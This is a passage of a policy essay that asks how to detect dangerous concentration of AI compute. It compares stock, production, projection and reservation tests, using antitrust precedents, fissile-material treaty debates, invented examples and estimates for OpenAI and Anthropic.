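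Applied to chips, this reasoning favours measuring a maker by its share of new production. Used and rented H100s compete with Nvidia's latest chips, but Nvidia made them, and how many chips it sells today affects how much competition it will face from old chips later. Hand's distinction between the moment and the longer run also applies to the question of which period is decisive. Existing chips limit what a maker can do over a few months, but over several years its past output looks more like the result of its own decisions.

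The comparison fails when the actor is a buyer. Alder's rivals did not get their chips from Alder, so Alder has never controlled those chips. Even for a maker, Hand's idea of control is narrow. Alcoa could influence how much scrap there would be, but it couldn't tell a scrap dealer what to do with it, just as Nvidia can't run its own models on the chips it has sold. Hand was concerned with prices and competition, so it was reasonable to attribute the old metal to its maker, but someone worried about an army of AI workers should attribute the chips to whoever can use them.

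Chips also differ physically from aluminium. Recycled aluminium can replace new metal in many uses, but only after someone has scrapped the product it was in. A chip works for its owner from the start and can compete with new chips without being recycled.

Hand's decision to count the ingot that Alcoa used itself applies better to AI chips. He counted it because every product Alcoa made from its own metal reduced other manufacturers' demand for ingot. Leaving out what a company keeps would distort a count of AI chips even more. Google kept most of its TPUs for its own data centres in 2025, so counting only chips offered for sale would have classed the world's largest owner of AI compute as a minor supplier.

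New production by others eventually weakened Alcoa. The government had built aluminium plants during the war and sold many of them to two rivals, Reynolds and Kaiser. By 1950 Alcoa had only about half of the country's capacity for making new aluminium, and a judge declined to break it up.

### General Dynamics and the promised coal

The other case was decided on the companies' future prospects. The government wanted to undo the combination of two coal producers, Freeman and United Electric, under General Dynamics. Together they mined just over a fifth of Illinois coal, and the number of producers in the market had fallen from 144 to 39 in a decade. Under existing precedent, the government had a strong case.

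In 1974 the Supreme Court ruled against the government by five votes to four. Power companies bought most of the coal under long contracts, so a mine's output in a given year mainly reflected deals it had made years before. A producer's influence over new deals came from coal in the ground that it had not yet promised to anyone. United Electric was the fifth-largest producer in Illinois but only tenth by reserves, and it had already committed most of those reserves. The majority therefore concluded that losing it as an independent company would make little difference to future competition. The dissenters were less sure that it could not have found more coal to mine.

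By this reasoning, last year's share of chip production can be as misleading as the share of installed chips, since both result from old decisions. A supplier's influence over who gets new chips depends on capacity it hasn't yet sold. Samsung had sold out of high-bandwidth memory for 2027 by autumn 2026, so even a large share of 2027 output would be a poor measure of its power to choose between buyers. Unless its customers cancelled, that power applied mostly to 2028 and later.

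Commitments weakened United Electric because it had promised its coal to others. A lab with signed contracts for chips is the buyer, so the test is reversed and its commitments are a strength. If Alder had contracts for most of next year's chips, they would help it keep its majority, while Birch's 60% of this year's production would be weak evidence of its share next year. The value of such contracts depends on their terms, and some, like OpenAI's letters of intent for memory, guarantee little.

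The Court's reasoning would also have been different for chips. Power stations burn the coal they buy, so the judges had no installed stock to weigh, whereas last year's chips are still running. Mining coal also uses up the reserve, while a factory that makes a million chips this year can make another million next year. A chipmaker with a full order book is therefore in a much better position than United Electric was, because its capacity becomes available again when the contracts end.

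Courts can still use market shares under the ruling. They usually start from current sales and leave it to the companies to show why those figures mislead. It is reasonable to treat production shares the same way, because an interested party can manipulate forecasts of future supply more easily than records of past deliveries.

### Fissile material: ban production, or include the stockpiles?

Arms control offers the closest precedent for a dispute between those who own a large stock and those who don't. Fissile material, mainly plutonium and highly enriched uranium, can sustain the chain reaction in a nuclear weapon. In 1993 the UN General Assembly called for a treaty to ban producing it for weapons. Countries have disagreed ever since about whether the treaty should also cover existing material.

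In 1995 the Canadian diplomat Gerald Shannon found a formula for starting talks without first deciding whether a treaty would cover existing stocks of fissile material. The negotiating mandate mentioned only a ban on producing the material for nuclear weapons, but Shannon noted in his report that any country could raise the subject of existing stocks during the talks. In 2009 the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva adopted a plan to begin negotiations, but the conference works by consensus, and Pakistan blocked the talks from starting.

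Pakistan objects that a ban on new production would preserve the existing gaps between stockpiles. The United States and Russia each have hundreds of tonnes of highly enriched uranium, while independent estimates give Pakistan only a few tonnes. If one country has 500 tonnes and another has 5 tonnes and makes 0.2 tonnes a year, a ban on production would fix the ratio at 100:1, because the material lasts for thousands of years. Pakistan worries most about India, which has more plutonium that it could turn into weapons. Since 2008 India has also been able to import uranium for its civilian reactors, which frees its own uranium for military use. India expects to benefit from such a freeze and supports a treaty limited to future production.

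A ban on producing fissile material for weapons would require almost no change from the countries with the largest stockpiles. The United States, Russia, Britain and France had all voluntarily stopped producing it by the mid-1990s, and analysts believe China had too. The treaty would legally require countries that were still producing it to stop as well, and would leave the largest holders enough material for future warheads and submarine fuel. Covering existing stocks would be much more intrusive, because these countries would have to declare how much they had, let inspectors check it and perhaps give some of it up.

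Supporters of a production ban also have a better argument than self-interest, because inspectors can already monitor enrichment and reprocessing plants, while nobody can measure old stockpiles precisely. When the US Department of Energy published its plutonium accounts in 1996, its records and physical inventory differed by 2.8 tonnes, enough for several hundred weapons. If the United States could not fully account for its own plutonium, an inspector would struggle to prove that another country was hiding none. Supporters also say that a ban would at least stop stockpiles from growing, and that reductions could follow. Critics doubt that the owners of large stockpiles would have much reason to negotiate reductions once their rivals had stopped producing.

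A ban on making AI chips would raise the same dispute, because it would preserve the large American lead over China in AI compute. An American government would have reason to prefer such a ban, and a Chinese government would have reason to demand limits on existing chips as well. The American advantage would eventually fade, because chips wear out far sooner than plutonium decays. Russian and American stocks of weapons uranium have shrunk during three decades of stalled talks, as both countries diluted some of their surplus into reactor fuel. The stock of AI chips exempt from a production ban would instead grow during talks, becoming 2.6 times as large with each year of delay if yearly growth were 2.6-fold.

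## What would a warning line using both measures look like?

A warning line can use existing chips, new production or both, because it limits nobody and so doesn't have to specify restricted chips or materials as a treaty does. At least four tests could show that an actor is close to controlling the world's AI compute. An actor meets the stock test if it has more than half of the installed chips, and the production test if it got more than half of the computing power made in the last twelve months. It meets the projection test if its current chips and expected purchases would give it more than half of the installed chips by a stated date. It meets the reservation test if it has reserved more than half of the coming year's supply of the input that most limits chip production, such as high-bandwidth memory.

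### Three invented actors

Suppose again that the stock triples and 10% of chips retire every year. Alder has 60% of the stock and Birch has 20%. Until today, both bought chips in proportion to what they already had. From today, Alder gets 40% of production and Birch gets 60%. In a separate example, Cedar also has 20% of the stock, but its share of production rises from 20% to 60% for one quarter and then returns to 20%.

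The conversion formula gives Birch 48% of the stock after one year and 56% after two, and Alder 46% and then 42%. Cedar peaks at 30%. A perfect warning would therefore flag Alder now, flag Birch well before month 14 and never flag Cedar.

| Test | Alder: majority until month 7 | Birch: majority from month 14 | Cedar: never a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | Flagged now | **Missed** until month 14 | Not flagged |
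| Production, last twelve months | Flagged for the first four months | Flagged in month 8 | Not flagged |
| Projection, two years ahead at current purchases | **Missed** | Flagged at once | **False alarm** for a quarter |
| Reservation, coming year | **Missed** | Flagged when it signs | Not flagged |

The production test does best here but gives only six months' notice of Birch's majority. Birch's new purchases take time to outweigh the earlier months when it got 20% of production, and by month 8 it already has 41% of the stock. A twelve-month count can't easily give early notice when the stock triples every year, because chips less than a year old make up 70% of the stock. If the stock grew by only 30% a year, the same test would flag Birch in month 9, about three years before its majority.

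The twelve-month count does not flag Cedar because one quarter is too short to affect it much. Even if Cedar had bought every chip made that quarter, it would have had only 49% of the year's production. A longer burst of buying would cause a false alarm. If Cedar got 60% of new chips for nine months, the test would flag it in month 8, though its share of the stock would peak at 44%.

During Cedar's big quarter, its figures look exactly like Birch's, so a projection from current purchases gives it a 56% share in two years. Cedar's contracts would show how the two differ. Using its actual later purchases lowers the projection to 21%.

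The warning also depends on how far ahead the projection goes. A one-year projection would not flag Birch until month 2, and if growth slowed to 30% a year, even a two-year projection would give Birch only 41%. The projection length should depend on how long a response would take. A government that needs three years to pass and enforce a rule needs to project at least three years ahead, and will have to accept more false alarms.

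### Getting the data and avoiding the tests

Companies know which chips they use, but outsiders find out late. Epoch AI published tentative estimates of the labs' end-of-2025 compute in May 2026 and a detailed version in September. With a five-month delay, the public would learn of Birch's majority in month 19. The estimates are also imprecise. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. With the same proportional error, an actor estimated to have 50% of the world's stock could have anywhere from 36% to 63%. A stock test would therefore need compulsory reporting or a warning line well below half.

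The simplest way for a lab to avoid the stock test is to rent its chips, since a count by owner would put OpenAI and Anthropic near zero. A count by user could still miss the compute that cloud partners use to serve a lab's models. Suppose a lab uses 55% of the world's compute, including 40% of that to serve customers. If its cloud partners took over that work, the lab's share would fall to 33%, although the same chips would be running the same models. Epoch AI already has to treat the two labs differently. It includes the compute that partners use to serve Anthropic's models, because Anthropic pays for it and books all the revenue. OpenAI does not pay for the compute Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models, and has received no share of the resulting revenue since April 2026.

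Production data come mainly from chip designers, who know what they deliver each quarter but may not know the final user, because a server maker or cloud company often buys the chips first. Sales can also differ from production. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025, equal to roughly 5% of the computing power sold that year. An actor trying to stay under the line could ask a supplier to hold finished chips for it, or split its orders among several companies it controls.

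A company could also take over older chips. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with about 280,000 H100-equivalents. That was equal to nearly a quarter of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025, but most of the chips had been running for over a year, so the production test would have missed them.

A projection needs delivery dates. The labs and cloud companies have them in their contracts, and lenders see many of those contracts before they finance a data centre, but the public sees less. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) tracks the gigawatts that frontier labs have contracted for, and separates Nvidia chips already deployed from those that owners are installing or have only announced. A dollar total, such as the one in The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, is harder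 to use because it doesn't show when the chips will arrive, and converting it to gigawatts depends on the assumed price and contract length. If all of that money went on five-year rentals at $12.5 million per megawatt a year, it would pay for about 8 gigawatts. An actor could keep its projected share low by signing short leases and renewing them, or by taking options instead of placing firm orders.

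The reservation test can warn earliest, because buyers book capacity before factories make the chips. But only suppliers and their customers know the terms, and the test has to cover whichever input is scarcest. The main shortage appears to have moved from packaging to high-bandwidth memory during 2025, so a test based on packaging at the start of that year would have covered the wrong input by the end. The test also has to measure each buyer's share of total capacity, because an early buyer can hold most of the reservations while most of the capacity is still unsold.

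An actor can avoid the reservation test by letting its chip designer make the reservation. Nvidia took 69% of high-bandwidth memory in 2025, so the test would have flagged Nvidia without showing which of its customers would get the chips. Nvidia would also meet the stock and production tests if they counted chips by designer. Its chips supply over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, and Stead and Hobbs report in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that it made 83% of AI chip sales by value in early 2026. To be useful, the tests have to count chips by who controls how they are used.

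### The projection test on OpenAI and Anthropic

At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 18% of the world's working compute, and they had received 21% of the compute added that year. A projection from those two figures would never flag them, because their share of working compute would level off at 21%. It also wouldn't flag them if their share of new compute stayed at 30%, Dylan Patel's figure for 2026, or at 45%, the middle of his range for 2027. They would reach a majority of working compute only if their share of new compute kept rising past half.

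The table starts from the 23% of computing power that Patel's figures imply for the end of 2026 and assumes that the two labs get 45% of production in 2027. The retirement rate is 0.10 except in the row based on Patel's additions, which leaves out retirements and counts each new gigawatt as four old ones.

| Yearly growth of world computing power | Labs' share, end of 2027 | End of 2028, with 50% of that year's production | With 60% | With 75% |
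|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 38% | 46% | 53% | 64% |
| 2.6-fold | 37% | 46% | 52% | 62% |
| Patel's additions (2.2-fold, then 1.8-fold) | 35% | 41% | 46% | 52% |
| 1.3-fold | 30% | 36% | 39% | 43% |

If the labs' share of production rose by another 15 points in 2028, as it would in 2027, it would reach 60%. That would give them a majority of installed compute by the end of 2028 at 2.6-fold growth, but not on Patel's own figures for world additions. At 30% growth, even three-quarters of production would not give them a majority.

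The effect of a slowdown also depends on its cause. The table keeps the labs' share of production fixed, but their contracts may instead fix the amount they buy. Suppose they have contracts for 22.5 gigawatts in 2027, and other buyers cancel orders, so the world adds 40 gigawatts instead of 50. The labs would then get 56% of production, and their share of the stock would reach 39% at the end of 2027 instead of 35%.

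Patel's purchase figures may also be too high. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 was "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity. If each lab had 12 gigawatts at the end of that year, the two would get about 23% of the year's additions, and their share of the stock would stay at 23%. Patel's estimate is probably the better guide because it is more recent and draws on contracts the labs had signed by August. Still, both forecasts are credible, and whether this test gives a warning can depend on which one is used.

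Neither lab comes close to a majority on its own. If the two have equal amounts of compute, each will have about 19% of the world's total at the end of 2027 with 2.6-fold growth. To get a majority by the end of 2028, one of them would need two-thirds of all the compute produced that year. Any flag in 2028 would therefore depend on adding the two competitors together.

### Would a production line just flag success?

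One objection to a warning line based on new production is that companies with good products buy more chips. Epoch AI puts OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. Their compute purchases also rose sharply that year, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. If crossing the line led to limits on purchases, customers would lose capacity, and weaker competitors would have a reason to lobby for strict enforcement.

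For single companies this is not yet a practical problem, since even Google got only about a quarter of new chips in 2025. But the objection is right that a share can't show danger by itself. Stead and Hobbs define extreme AI-driven power concentration by three conditions: AI lets a small group acquire power, the group uses that power to severely disempower most people, and the result becomes entrenched. A share of compute is evidence only about the first condition. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that anyone predicting catastrophe from concentration must explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail.

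Commercial success offers little reassurance, since a company that got its chips by pleasing customers can do as much with them as one that got them by force. Evidence about what the company does with its chips and who could stop it would be more useful.

One sign is how much of a lab's compute serves outside customers. Patel suggested on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a customer such as the trading firm Jane Street, which sponsors the podcast, might make $300–500 million from a megawatt for which it pays a lab $100 million. While customers earn returns like these, much of the benefit goes to people outside the lab. Suppose a lab with 30% of the world's compute cut its customers' portion from 40% to 10%. Its internal use would rise from 18% of the world's compute to 27%, and none of the four tests would detect the change. This would be more worrying than a rise in purchases to meet customer demand,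 though a lab that serves many customers could still turn them away at short notice.

Regulators would also need to know how far a lab's internal models are ahead of everyone else's. Compute is a poor guide to this. Patel says the leading Chinese labs, apart from ByteDance's, have at most 100–200 megawatts each, yet their models do not seem far behind. That comparison uses public models. If a lab kept its best model private for six months and used it to speed up its own research, outsiders would need access to internal test results to detect the gap.

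It also matters who can still say no to the company's leaders. Like rulers, company leaders have depended on people who can refuse them, and Stead and Hobbs give boards and senior executives as examples. A company that still needs thousands of employees, has customers who can switch to a rival and depends on suppliers who can refuse it is less dangerous than one with the same chips and none of those constraints. Buying chips and leaving them idle, or demanding that suppliers not serve competitors, would be evidence that a company is trying to weaken rivals, although idle chips may only be waiting for electricity.

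### Using the tests together

There are good reasons to use each test. The stock test measures what an actor can do now, which matters most if the decisive period is short. The production test relies on records of past deliveries, which are harder to dispute than forecasts. The projection test estimates the stock share at the date that matters, and the reservation test can provide a warning while suppliers still have time to change their plans.

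Requiring an actor to meet both the stock and production tests would lose the early warning, because it would not flag Birch until month 14. Flagging anyone who met any of the tests would catch both Alder and Birch but also flag Cedar. It seems better to use the tests in stages, with mild consequences at first.

Suppose an actor must show a regulator its contracts and say who uses its chips if it has a majority of one quarter's production, or of the coming year's supply of a binding input. The regulator then uses the contracts to project the actor's stock. It investigates the actor's models, internal use and outside checks only if the actor has a majority of installed chips or is due to get one. Birch would have to make these disclosures after its first quarter, and the projection would lead to an investigation about 11 months before it gained its majority. Cedar would also have to disclose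 its contracts, but they would show its share falling, so the regulator would not investigate further. Alder's current majority would justify an investigation, even though Alder was due to lose it in month 7.

Quarterly estimates would sometimes be wrong, but an unnecessary disclosure does far less harm than an unnecessary limit on purchases. The disclosure rule would have to cover everyone acting for the same party, or that party could split its orders and stay below every line. The rule would also work only where a regulator had legal power over the party. An American regulator could demand contracts from OpenAI, but to assess a Chinese company it would have to rely on customs records, satellite images and estimates of domestic production, so the warning would come later and be less certain.
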